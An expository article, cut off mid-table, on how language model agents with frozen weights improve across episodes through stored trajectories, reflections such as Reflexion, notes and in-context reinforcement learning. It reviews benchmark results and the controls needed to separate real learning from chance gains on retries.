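# How language model agents adapt across episodes without updating their weights

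## Frozen weights, episodes and the ways experience can carry over

A language model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, calling a web service or answering a user, and reads the result of each before choosing the next. Its behaviour depends on the model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, and on its context, all the text the model can read when it produces its next output. In most deployed agents the weights are frozen, meaning they don't change while the agent is in use. Such an agent can still do better on Friday than it did on Monday, but only if text from Monday's work is in its context. Methods for putting it there range from pasting in an old transcript to letting the agent keep and edit its own files.

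Developers leave the weights alone because changing them is expensive and risky. According to Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) in *Learning on the Job*, it requires training infrastructure, may destroy old abilities, and calls for new evaluation and safety checks after every update. Research in 1989 had already shown that a neural network trained on one task after another could overwrite what it had learned before, an effect known as catastrophic interference (*Continual Learning Exam*, 2026). Some agents do learn through their weights, and *Continual Learning Exam* includes them in its definition of continual learning, in which experience may update the model's parameters, the stored state of the harness (the software around the model that runs its tools and manages its context and memory), or both. When the weights are frozen, experience can update only the harness's stored state.

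An episode is one attempt at a task, or one working session, after which the harness normally clears the context. Even within an episode, the model retains nothing between calls. Anthropic documents the main programming interface for its Claude models as stateless by default, meaning the application sends the full conversation again with each request. Continuity within an episode therefore comes from text that the harness keeps resending, and the episode ends when the harness stops resending it. An agent that worked out a difficult customer request today will, as Tablan and colleagues put it, start from zero when the same request arrives tomorrow.

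### The fixed policy and the changing text

Write θ for the frozen weights, x for the task, h for the record of the current episode so far, and z for any text that the harness has brought in from earlier episodes. The agent draws its next action a from a probability distribution, its policy:

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, h, z)$$

The context is x, h and z together. Since θ never changes, the probabilities can change only if one of these texts does. When the agent starts a second attempt at the same task, x is the same and h is empty again. If z is also empty, the agent starts with the same probabilities as it did the first time. It may still act differently, because the model samples its output at random.

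What links one episode to the next is external memory, text stored outside the model. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe it with a reading operation and an updating operation. They apply both at every step of an agent's work, but the same pair fits the passage between episodes. Let M be the memory before episode k, τ the trajectory of that episode (its observations, actions and outcome) and f the feedback on it:

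$$z_k = \mathrm{Read}(M_k, x_k), \qquad M_{k+1} = \mathrm{Update}(M_k, \tau_k, f_k)$$

*Memento-Skills* (2026), which presents an agent that stores experience as folders of instructions and code, puts reading and acting into a single formula:

$$\pi(a \mid s, M) = \sum_{c \in M} \mu(c \mid s, M)\; p_{\mathrm{LLM}}(a \mid s, c)$$

Here s is the present situation, c is a stored item, μ is the probability of retrieving that item, and the last factor is the frozen model's probability of taking action a after reading it. That last factor never changes, but the agent's overall policy changes whenever an item enters the memory or the retrieval rule changes. *Memento-Skills* also trains the retriever, so its language model is frozen but the system as a whole is not.

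### One failure, carried over in four forms

Suppose a user asks an agent how many contacts are in an address book that holds 23. The agent calls the address book's API, the interface through which programs request data. The API returns five contacts per page unless the caller asks for more, and the agent reads only the first page and answers "five". Real agents often make this mistake. Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, read hundreds of trajectories from two agents, one of them IBM's CUGA, and found that failures rarely came from missing knowledge. The model knew the API but still handled its pages wrongly.

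The agent can't tell from the episode itself that it has gone wrong, since five is a plausible number of contacts. The learning loop needs feedback, which is information from outside the model about how the attempt went. Here a test compares the answer with the true count and reports a failure. The agent or the harness then writes something to memory. At the start of a later episode, the harness puts it back into the context, or the agent searches for it. The agent then acts again with different text in its context. The loop can fail at any of these steps. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may fail to retrieve stored information, or may retrieve it and misuse it, so a growing memory is not in itself evidence of learning.

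What the agent writes can take very different forms.

| Form | What would carry over in the example |
|---|---|
| Raw trajectory | The request for the contact list, the five contacts that came back, the answer "5", the test result "failed" |
| Reflection | "I answered after a single call. The list probably continues on further pages. Next time I should request those before counting." |
| Note | "Contacts API: returns 5 entries per page by default." |
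| General rule | "When an API returns a list, keep requesting pages until one holds fewer entries than the page limit." |

The raw trajectory keeps everything, including details whose importance nobody has noticed yet, but it contains no diagnosis and takes up a lot of context. Replacing it with a written diagnosis may not help. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?*, took 181 failed attempts by gpt-5.4-mini to repair bugs in Python projects and had the model retry each one, sometimes with the transcript of the failure and sometimes with a lesson that the same model had written from that transcript. Retries with the lesson succeeded 1.7 percentage points less often than retries with the transcript, with a 95% interval from 8.7 points worse to 4.9 points better. Writing the lesson took an extra model call and brought no visible benefit,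 at least on the tests that had exposed the bug.

That result concerns a second try at the same bug, but on a different task the details of a trajectory can hurt performance. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that received a trajectory from another benchmark, copied its commands literally and crashed because they did not fit the new environment. More abstract advice about how to approach such problems led to a successful solution. This is a single case study, but the mechanism is plausible.

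A reflection, text in which the model explains why an attempt failed and what to do differently, supplies the diagnosis and a plan. What it loses is the evidence for them. The test reported only "failed", and as Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, observe, one such label for a whole trajectory does not reveal which of the many actions caused the outcome. The model has to guess. It might just as well have concluded that the address book contained duplicates, and a later reader of the reflection could not tell the good guess from the bad one. Lee and colleagues tested a remedy in which every lesson keeps a link to the trajectory behind it. Averaged over eight sets of test tasks, the agent scored 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with lessons and links. (In the last condition it also had an instruction to follow the links when in doubt,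 so the 3.2 points measure access and instruction together.)

Notes are text that the agent writes and edits itself, usually as files. Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for example, lets Claude create, change and delete files that persist between sessions. The note in the example records a fact about the environment, that the page size is five, which helps with any task that uses the contacts API. It doesn't record how the agent came to believe this or how sure it was. Liao and colleagues describe a service that times out a few times, perhaps because of a temporary limit on requests. The agent stores "API X failed" and avoids the service from then on, so it never makes the observation that would correct the note.

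The general rule applies most widely, to songs and payments as well as contacts. Such rules often come from consolidation, the rewriting of several trajectories or notes into shorter general lessons. Jayaram and colleagues found nearly the same rule as the one in the table in their own system. It made the agent fail a task that it had solved without any memory, even though the rule looks sensible and several episodes had produced it independently. The agent assumed a page limit of 20, but the API's default was 5, so when the first page held five entries, the agent concluded that it had reached the end. In the address book, the rule would reproduce the failure it came from because it leaves out the page size, which the note had included. Jayaram and colleagues repaired the rule by hand so that the agent passes an explicit page limit and continues until a page comes back empty.

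### Why a successful retry does not prove learning

If the agent reads a reflection, tries again and reports 23 contacts, it may have succeeded by chance rather than because of the reflection. Suppose the agent carries nothing over and has a 40% probability of requesting the later pages on each attempt. It fails three times in a row with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, so it succeeds at least once in 78.4% of cases. Across many such tasks, the share solved so far would climb from 40% after one attempt to 64% after two and 78.4% after three, without any learning.

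To measure the effect of memory, an agent with memory is compared with a control that makes independent retries, in which the same agent gets the same number of attempts from the same starting state but sees no text from earlier attempts. Only the margin over this control can count as an effect of memory. Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *VRL-Bench*, ran the control on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with an agent built on GPT-4o-mini. Without memory, the share of solved questions rose from 36% after the first attempt to 50% after the fifth. With the agent's reflections on its failures in the context, it reached 49%. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, reflections raised the six-attempt success rate of GPT-5.4 nano from 39% to 55% compared with independent retries, but lowered that of GLM-4.7-FlashX from 50% to 46%.

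The control has to be run rather than calculated from the formula above, which assumes that every task has the same chance of success. If each HotPotQA question had an independent 36% chance, five attempts would solve 1 − 0.64⁵, or about 89% of them, far above the 50% that Bai and colleagues observed. In practice, the agent can solve some tasks nearly always and others almost never. If half the tasks in a set have an 80% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 40%, but three attempts solve only 49.6%. Bug repairs also varied widely in difficulty. Ye and colleagues gave each of the 181 failures five retries, one plain and four with some form of memory, and 63 failed every time while 17 succeeded every time. The plain retry repaired 29.8% and the retry with the transcript repaired 39.2%, so the transcript accounts for at most 9.4 points of the latter figure (95% interval for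 the difference: −0.5 to +18.9).

Whenever an agent retries a task with memory, it also learns that an earlier attempt failed, which might by itself make it more careful. Ye and colleagues tested this with another control, in which they told the agent only that an earlier attempt had failed, and found no significant effect.

A stateless baseline extends the idea from one task to a whole series. The agent works through the same tasks with nothing carried over from earlier episodes. The gain is the score with carried-over experience minus this baseline, which some benchmarks normalise further. Counting the successes at each attempt separately is more informative than counting the tasks solved at least once, because the latter count can rise by chance alone. Tablan and colleagues counted successes this way in a test where the model Mistral Large attempted each of 97 simulated banking requests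 four times. The stateless agent's success rate stayed flat. An agent that received the verified solution after each failure, and could write a rule from it, solved 9 requests in the first round, then 18, 16 and 23. When the agent was told only whether it was right or wrong, the count rose from 5 to 14. The researchers ran each condition only once, and they work for the company that makes the memory system they tested.

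Random variation between runs can also make memory look harmful. When Lee and colleagues reran their agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had solved in most of its earlier runs. So if an agent with memory fails 5% of previously solved tasks, the memory may not have caused any of those failures.

### Retrying a task and transferring to another

Retrying the same task and transferring to a related one are separate abilities, and a method may support only one. An agent that has stored "the answer is 23" will pass every retry of the address book task but do no better on anything else. Reflexion, a 2023 method in which an agent reflects on each failed attempt, stores its reflections separately for each task. The later ExpeL extracts rules from many tasks for use on new ones. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) draws this contrast between the two methods. Some retries fall between repetition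 and transfer. In experiments by Bai and colleagues, a retry on WebShop repeats the same shopping goal, but a retry on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page exercises, presents a new instance of the same exercise, so a stored procedure can still work where a stored answer may be useless.

Testing for transfer requires held-out tasks, meaning tasks that contributed nothing to the memory. The banking experiment had none, and Tablan and colleagues say they did not measure performance on unseen kinds of task. The agent attempted all 97 requests once before retrying any, so it had lessons from earlier requests in memory when it reached the later ones. First-attempt success was still no better than the stateless baseline's, which hints that those lessons did not transfer. The improvement came from repeating the same requests. Tablan and colleagues suspect this is because each request in the benchmark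 depends on its own rule.

Jayaram and colleagues collected lessons from one part of AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps whose APIs have much in common, and tested the agent on 168 tasks from a separate part. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, putting all 191 lessons into the context raised the success rate from 79.8% to 89.3%, a gain of 16 tasks. About 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs, but gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The researchers treat a net difference of fewer than about five tasks as noise, and the gain of 16 is well above that.

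## Reflexion: writing down why an attempt failed

In Reflexion, a language model agent writes down why an attempt failed and reads its explanations before trying the same task again. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a less compute-intensive alternative to reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights according to the rewards it earns. Reflexion leaves the weights unchanged and relies on a few sentences of text instead. Researchers still use the method as a baseline for newer memory systems, so it has been tested on models released years later.

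### The loop, step by step

A language model, the actor, attempts the task. An evaluator then scores the finished trajectory, often only as pass or fail. The evaluator may be a second language model, a hand-written rule or a set of program tests. After a failure, a language model reads the trajectory, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection. The harness adds this text to memory, resets the environment and starts the next attempt. The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the agent runs out of attempts.

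In the notation of the previous section, with τ for the trajectory, f for the feedback and M for the memory, attempt k proceeds as follows:

$$f_k = \mathrm{Evaluate}(\tau_k), \qquad s_k = \mathrm{Reflect}(\tau_k, f_k, M_k), \qquad M_{k+1} = \mathrm{Last}_{\Omega}(M_k, s_k)$$

Here s is the new reflection, and the last function keeps only the newest Ω reflections. Shinn and colleagues set Ω to between 1 and 3 because the models of the time could read only a limited amount of text. Nothing needs to be searched for, since the whole memory goes into the context of the next attempt. In most of their experiments the old trajectory does not go with it, so whatever the agent is to learn from the failure has to be in the reflection. (In the programming experiments the actor also sees its previous code and the test results.)

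Reflect is the difficult step, because a result that says only "failed" does not show which action caused the failure. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

In one published example, an agent in a simulated bedroom has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searches the drawers, reaches desk 1, which holds both the mug and the lamp, and picks up the mug. Instead of switching on the lamp there, it goes to desk 2, which has no lamp, states that it has found one, and twice tries to use it. The attempt fails. In its reflection, the model writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, notes that the lamp is on desk 1, and plans to start there. On the second attempt, the agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, turns on the lamp and succeeds.

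Shinn and colleagues describe this as correcting a planning mistake, but the agent picked up the mug before using the lamp in both attempts, so the order can hardly have been the problem. The reflection worked despite its doubtful diagnosis, probably because it included the lamp's location, a fact about that one room.

### The original results and the feedback behind them

Shinn and colleagues tested Reflexion on ALFWorld, a collection of household tasks in text form. The environment reports when a task is complete but not when an attempt has failed, so they added a rule that stopped an attempt if the agent repeated an action with the same result for more than three cycles or took more than 30 actions. An agent built on GPT-3 completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 trials, a success rate 22 percentage points higher than the baseline's. The baseline agent restarted under the same rule but wrote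 no reflections, so the comparison controls for independent retries. The baseline stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. In many of its failures, it acted as if it were holding an object that it had never picked up.

This is good evidence that reflections help an agent that returns to the same room. Some of the benefit may come from remembering where things are rather than from understanding a mistake. Shinn and colleagues list searching the room thoroughly over several trials as one of two ways memory helped.

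HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. After each trial, the agent received an automatic check of whether its answer exactly matched the reference answer. On 100 questions, the accuracy of a GPT-4 agent that could search Wikipedia rose from 39% to 51% over successive trials. With the older model text-davinci-003, accuracy rose from 30% to 55%. In another test, GPT-4 started with the relevant articles and only had to reason about them, and its accuracy rose from 68% to 80%.

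Reflexion reports that agents without reflection never went on to solve a question they had missed on the first trial, which would mean that reflection caused the whole gain. A later experiment by Bai and colleagues casts doubt on this, because independent retries alone improved their agent on HotPotQA about as much as Reflexion improved GPT-4. An agent that retries only after the answer key marks it wrong also can never replace a right answer with a wrong one, an advantage few deployed agents have.

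In another HotpotQA experiment, Shinn and colleagues compared reflection with showing the agent its most recent trajectory. The agent scored 8 points higher with reflection than with the trajectory alone. Ye and colleagues found no such advantage when gpt-5.4-mini retried bug repairs, so the 2023 result may not carry over to other models or kinds of task.

On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the agent had no answer key, so GPT-4 wrote up to six tests for each problem, ran its program against them, and wrote a reflection if any failed. The share of Python problems it solved rose from 80.1% to 91.0%, the best published result at the time. The feedback was partly external, since an interpreter ran the code, but the expected outputs in the tests came from the model and could be wrong.

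Reflexion depends on the quality of the model's own tests, and on MBPP, another set of Python problems, it lowered the score from 80.1% to 77.1%. If a wrong program passes those tests, the agent submits it without reflecting. Of the programs that passed, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with only 1.4% on HumanEval. A faulty test that rejects a correct program does less damage, because the model may notice the bad test while reflecting and keep its program.

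Two of the original experiments showed no gain. On WebShop, the simulated shop from the previous section, the researchers stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that Reflexion can't solve tasks that demand a lot of varied exploration. Reflections helped GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop in the experiments of Bai and colleagues, so that conclusion was too general. The second experiment used starchat-beta, a weak open model, which solved 26% of the HumanEval problems with or without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues took this as a sign that only stronger models can specify useful corrections.

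### Results with other models

*MAR* (Ozer, Wang and colleagues, 2025) repeated two of the experiments. With Reflexion, GPT-3.5 rose from 32% to 44% on HotPotQA over five trials, and GPT-4 rose from 81.7% to 89.4% on HumanEval with a single reflection and retry. Both gains are similar to the original ones, though a little smaller.

Newer models also score higher with Reflexion. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), which compares memory designs, uses Reflexion as a baseline on ALFWorld. With Reflexion, success rose from 29.3% to 46.7% for Llama-4-Scout and from 72.7% to 98.0% for Gemma-4-31B. The stronger model gained more, which fits what Shinn and colleagues suspected.

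The results in *CoMem* (Shen, Shen and Yao, 2026) fit it less well. They ran Reflexion with two sizes of the open model Qwen3, as a baseline for their own memory system. Each pair of figures in the table gives the percentage solved directly, then the percentage solved with Reflexion.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 72.9 → 85.7 | 79.4 → 86.5 |
| HumanEval+ (programming) | 73.4 → 80.4 | 81.2 → 84.9 |
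| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 32.6 → 43.7 | 41.0 → 50.4 |
| HotpotQA (questions) | 74.6 → 87.4 | 82.4 → 92.6 |
| MuSiQue (questions) | 36.3 → 63.5 | 43.1 → 73.3 |

The smaller model gained more on four of the five benchmarks, perhaps because it had more room to improve. The gains are large, but Shen and colleagues compare an agent that reflects and tries again with a model that solves each problem directly, so some of the difference may come from the extra attempts rather than the reflection. In every domain the agent also received outside feedback, such as test results or a judgement of its answer.

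### Correction without outside feedback

Reflexion depends on external feedback to tell the agent that it failed. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), by Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues, argued that models fail to correct their own reasoning without such feedback. If that is right, a model that only rereads and reflects on its answer should do no better than before, and may do worse by abandoning correct answers.

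An experiment in the original Reflexion paper already pointed this way. Shinn and colleagues took the 50 hardest HumanEval problems, translated into the programming language Rust, and removed either the tests or the reflection:

| | Without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Without tests | 60% | 52% |
| With self-written tests | 60% | 68% |

The agent improved only when it used both reflection and tests. With reflection alone it did worse, because it could not tell when its program was already correct and kept editing it. Tests alone caught errors but did not lead to better programs. With 50 problems, however, each 8-point difference is only four problems, and random variation could account for a good part of it.

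Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, tested the objection more thoroughly and compared the models with people. Each person or model answered a question, then saw it again with the earlier answer and decided, without any new information, whether to keep or change that answer. The people were crowdworkers without special expertise, about four or five per question. The models were Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

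One of the tasks, MalAlgoQA, has 709 items. Each presents a mathematics question with a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and four lines of reasoning, one of which explains the choice. On the first pass, the average crowdworker scored 83.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.9%. After the second pass, the crowdworkers' average rose to 88.0% and Claude's score fell to 81.5%. The other four models' scores changed by between −1.4 and +0.5 points.

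The second task was to guess the rating, from 1 to 10, given in each of 908 film reviews. People's mean squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. All five models got worse, and Claude's error rose the most, from 1.59 to 2.06. On 250 questions about the order of events in time, people improved from 38.2% to 40.0%, while some models improved slightly and others got slightly worse.

Tao and colleagues also ran a control in which each model answered the questions again without seeing its first answer, and they repeated both conditions ten times. On MalAlgoQA, reflecting was statistically indistinguishable from answering again for four models and worse for Claude. On the film ratings, it was worse for all five. Reflection did significantly better in only one case, and the difference was small. On the questions about time, Claude scored 54.8% with reflection and 53.0% without (p = 0.002), although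 Tao and colleagues write that reflection was never significantly better than a fresh answer.

The instructions for the second pass may have caused part of the harm by inviting changes, since they presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the participant to agree or disagree with it. When the researchers instead told the models to revise only if they could identify a specific error, the models revised far less often and lost less accuracy on the film ratings, though they still lost some.

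Tao and colleagues explain the failure in terms of information. Let x be the question, y the right answer and ŷ the model's first answer. The model produced ŷ from x, so ŷ contains no evidence about y beyond what x already contained:

$$H(y \mid x, \hat{y}) = H(y \mid x)$$

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the right answer. On this account, a second look without outside information amounts to drawing another answer from the same source.

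The equation is sound, but it applies to an ideal reasoner that has already extracted everything from the question, which real reasoners have not done. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents. Anyone who checks this answer finds that the bat would then cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20, which reveals the error without outside help. The crowdworkers in the experiment also improved without new information, so the equation can't explain why the models did not. The models' failure to improve is an empirical finding about particular models and prompts, and training might change it. A model such as DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, may also have already checked its work by the time it gives its first answer.

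Newer models have shown the same pattern so far. Tao and colleagues ran the MalAlgoQA test five times with each of two models. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 96.8% to 96.4%, and GPT-5.2's fell from 84.2% to 83.1%. They did not report the other two tasks for these models.

### What one bit of feedback can do

The same researchers then added minimal external feedback by telling each model whether its first answer on MalAlgoQA was correct, without revealing the right answer. All five models did better than with unaided reflection, by between 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 and 7.4 points for GPT-4o.

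Most of the benefit did not come from repairing mistakes. Once a model has been told that its choice among four options is wrong, a random guess among the other three is right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 repaired 41.3% of its wrong answers and Claude 37.2%, somewhat better than guessing. GPT-4o repaired 33.4%, the same as guessing. Mistral Large and Llama repaired only about 17%, worse than guessing, presumably because they repeated the same answer or chose another for the same reason.

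What the bit of feedback did reliably was protect the answers that were already right. The models kept at least 97% of them. Mistral Large began with 75% right, kept 97.8% of those and repaired 17.1% of the rest:

$$0.75 \times 0.978 + 0.25 \times 0.171 = 0.776$$

Its accuracy with unaided reflection was 74.1%.

Failing to notice mistakes was not the models' only problem. On MalAlgoQA, without any feedback, they changed their wrong answers roughly 3 to 21 times as often as their right ones, but their accuracy still didn't rise. On the film ratings, the two rates were much closer. These results support a modified form of the 2023 objection. Models often have some idea of which answers are doubtful, but they don't turn it into better answers without outside feedback, and when they are told only that an answer is wrong, only the stronger models do better than guessing.

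These tests consist of single questions, which an agent answers without acting in an environment. In ALFWorld, an agent collects observations, such as seeing a lamp on desk 1, so its trajectory contains information that the task description lacked. This is probably why Reflexion can help more there than the results on multiple-choice questions suggest.

### Reflections that lead the agent astray

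A failed test shows the agent that something is wrong, but the agent has to work out the cause and the fix in its reflection. Ozer and colleagues describe a case in which the reflection described a different task from the one assigned. The problem, from HumanEval, is to write a function called double_the_difference. Despite its name, the function should add up the squares of the odd positive numbers in a list and ignore negative numbers and non-integers. For the list 1, 2, 3, the correct result is 1 + 9 = 10.

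The agent's first program attempted this and failed. In its reflection, the model concluded that the function was supposed to double the difference of the elements in the list, instead of looking for the bug, and the agent rewrote the whole program to match. If "difference" means the largest element minus the smallest, the new program returns 4 for the list 1, 2, 3. The first program may have needed only a small repair, but the second addressed a different problem, so debugging it could not have produced a correct solution.

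The model probably took the false description from the function's name. Misunderstanding the task would explain a failed test as well as a bug would, and once the reflection saying so was in memory, the agent followed it instead of the original description.

Ozer and colleagues found that a more common problem in the same logs was reflections that repeated the original mistake. The model restated or defended its faulty reasoning, and its next program contained the same loop or off-by-one error. They attribute this to having one model act, judge and reflect. In their remedy, multi-agent Reflexion (MAR), several copies of the model criticise the failed attempt in different roles, such as a sceptic and a strict logician. A judge then combines the criticisms into one reflection.

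With GPT-3.5, MAR scored 47% on HotPotQA against 44% for ordinary Reflexion, and 82.6% on HumanEval against 76.4%. MAR needed about three times as many model calls. The HumanEval comparison may be uneven, because Ozer and colleagues allowed MAR three trials per problem but describe only two for their replication of Reflexion.

Using several critics doesn't help if the feedback is wrong. In one HotPotQA run with MAR, the agent correctly identified a Californian brewery as "Stone Brewing Co.", but the reference answer was "Stone Brewing", so the exact-match check rejected it. The agent's reflections then led it to look for a different brewery, and on its fifth trial it used all six of its permitted actions searching and gave no answer.

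### How often the second attempt repeats the first mistake

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) measured how common such repetition is, which anecdotes from logs can't show, using a task with many acceptable answers. They asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions such as the bat-and-ball problem. Each item had to have a tempting wrong answer and a single correct one, and could not copy an existing item. Three language models judged every item, and any one of them could reject it.

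The eight models were GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Claude 3.7, DeepSeek Reasoner, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick. Each went through eight sessions of four items. For every rejected item, the model had to explain the failure, write advice for itself, and try again with that advice. In a control condition, it simply tried again.

Only 59 of the 256 initial items were valid. The second attempt raised the average pass rate from 23.0% to 44.1%. But 567 second attempts failed, and 484 of these (85.36%) failed in the same category as the first attempt. That percentage covers only cases where both attempts failed, not all cases where reflection was used.

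The match rate also has to be compared with chance, because a few kinds of failure, mainly copying or slightly varying an existing item, were very common. If the second failures had been drawn at random from the observed mix, 74.69% would have matched the first. The actual rate was 10.7 points higher, which is well beyond random variation (p = 0.0001) but a much smaller effect than the headline figure suggests.

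In the control condition, models simply tried again, and they repeated the category in 88.8% of their failures. Models that used one of the three forms of written advice did so in 83.6% to 84.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Plain retries recovered about as many valid items as two of the forms of advice. Advice written as an explanation recovered about one more item, but this advantage was not significant for six of the eight models when considered individually. Weatherhead and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from trying again, and their data support this. Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more than the others.

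In one session, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double their area every day. It wrongly reasoned that the riddle, though widely shared, was not part of the test. After the rejection, it repeated this argument and submitted the riddle again. The model had the rule against copying in its context and even mentioned it, but did not apply it correctly to the riddle.

The models' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human raters, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.54 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). Two human raters agreed with each other about as well before they discussed their differences.

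### From a correct diagnosis to a changed action

To learn whether better reflections lead to better behaviour, researchers need to know what a correct reflection would have been. *BenchTrace* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a dataset for this purpose, with 1,821 recorded episodes from six kinds of task, including ALFWorld, text adventure games and travel planning. Two language models marked the important mistakes in each episode, and a human expert settled their disagreements.

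A model under test reads an episode and answers questions at three levels. For detection, it says whether the agent's performance had room for improvement. For localisation, it names the steps where things went wrong. For diagnosis, it receives the correct steps and explains the mistake. Huang and colleagues tested two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4.1:

| | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: share correct | 94.9% | 94.1% |
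| Localisation: average overlap with the marked steps | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Diagnosis: correct type of mistake | 45.1% | 55.8% |
| Diagnosis: score of the written explanation, from 0 to 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The high detection scores mean little. Every episode in the dataset contains a mistake, so a model that always answered "yes" would score 100%. In the adventure games, the question also includes how many of the possible points the agent earned.

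Both models passed all three levels in fewer than 30% of the episodes. To pass localisation, a model had to name a range of steps that overlapped the range of the actual mistake by at least 0.6, measured as the number of steps in both ranges divided by the number in either. If the mistake spans steps 10 to 14 and the model names steps 8 to 16, the overlap is 5/9, or 0.56, and the model fails. This strict threshold contributes to the low pass rate, but wrong diagnoses caused more of the failures than wrong locations.

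In a second part of the benchmark, an agent first learns from recorded episodes, one of which contains a particular type of mistake. It then takes over a different recording, or sometimes the same one, just before a mistake of that type occurs. Huang and colleagues count how often it avoids the mistake. For errors confined to a single step, they compared these outcomes with the quality of the reflection:

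| What the reflection got right | Cases | Avoided the mistake | Avoided it in all other cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,302 | 38.5% | 25.0% (difference not significant) |
| Detection and localisation | 745 | 34.6% | 39.6% |
| Detection, localisation and diagnosis | 363 | 48.5% | 37.3% |

The agent avoided the mistake more often only when the reflection was fully correct. The second row includes the third row's 363 cases. In the other 382, the model found the right steps but explained them wrongly, and the agent avoided the mistake only about 21% of the time. That is below the average for all the other reflections, most of which had not found the right steps. A wrong explanation of the right steps may be especially misleading, since it prompts the agent to change something exactly where the problem lies. But these figures are correlations, and some mistakes may be easy both to diagnose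 and to avoid, in which case the good reflection need not have been the cause.

Reflexion achieved little under these conditions. With Qwen3-32B on ALFWorld, the agent avoided the mistake in 16.1% of cases with Reflexion and 15.4% with no memory, and its average progress through the tasks was the same to within 0.1 points. These results are compatible with the 130 tasks solved in 2023 because the setups differed. In the original experiment, the agent returned to an identical room up to a dozen times and reflected on its own failures there. In this benchmark, it read recordings, often of other tasks, with up to nine irrelevant episodes in between, and had one chance to apply what it had learned.

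Huang and colleagues infer from the adventure games that agents forget early lessons as more episodes follow. This seems likely for some of the methods they tested, but the avoidance rate of an agent without memory, which had nothing to forget, also fell from 23.3% to 8.3% as the number of episodes grew from one to ten, so the test cases must have differed in difficulty. Reflexion stayed ahead of that agent throughout, by 3.4 points after one episode and 8.4 after ten.

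The benchmark does not show how well current models would diagnose failures, and they might do far better. GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B are much weaker than the best current models, as are the eight models that Weatherhead and colleagues tested. The most recent model in the three studies is GPT-5.2, which Tao and colleagues ran on only one task. Ye and colleagues used a newer model, gpt-5.4-mini, but did not score its diagnoses.

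Even an accurate reflection may be too specific to help with other tasks. When agents were tested immediately after learning from a different adventure game, Reflexion and the five other learning methods all scored below the agent without memory. Reflexion reached 20.1% of the possible progress, compared with 23.9% for the agent without memory. Huang and colleagues quote a reflection on a detective game in which the model recorded that the restaurant to the north is a deadly trap and that the mayor's house should be visited first. This is valuable in another attempt at that game. A second reflection on the same game contains advice that an agent could also use in other games, such as examining every object a character hands over and avoiding places that have proved fatal before.

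## In-context reinforcement learning: past answers and rewards as examples

A harness can also store each input with the model's answer and the reward that answer earned, without a reflection. It puts this list into the prompt and asks the model about the next input. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. The agent should repeat what earned a reward and avoid what didn't, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but its weights stay frozen.

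The prompt resembles few-shot prompting, the older practice of showing a model a few solved examples. In few-shot prompting, someone supplies the correct answer to each example. Here the prompt holds only the model's own answer ŷ and a reward r, so a failure rules out one answer without revealing the right one. If each episode consists of a single answer, the text carried over to episode t is

$$z_t = \big((x_1, \hat y_1, r_1), \ldots, (x_{t-1}, \hat y_{t-1}, r_{t-1})\big)$$

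Nobody has to write correct answers in advance, but something has to judge the answers the model gives.

### Five classification tasks

*LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on five classification tasks. In Banking77, the model reads a bank customer's question and assigns it one of 77 labels, such as "declined transfer". CLINC150 has 150 labels for requests to an assistant, and NLU has 68 for commands to a household robot. In TREC and TREC-fine, the model sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, using 6 and 50 labels respectively. The prompt did not list the possible labels. After each answer, the harness added a sentence indicating whether it was correct, but never gave the right label.

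The model worked through 5,000 or 10,000 inputs per task. Every 500 steps, the researchers measured its accuracy on 500 held-out inputs, so the results show transfer to new inputs rather than repetition of earlier answers.

The experiments compared three ways of filling the prompt. The naive version included every past episode and dropped the oldest when the context was full. The second version kept only the successes. The third also kept only successes, but gave each one a 10% chance of entering the prompt and drew a new selection for every input. The table shows the final accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent. The last column shows ordinary few-shot prompting with as many correct examples as fit.

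| Task | No examples | Every episode | All successes | Random tenth of successes | Correct answers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
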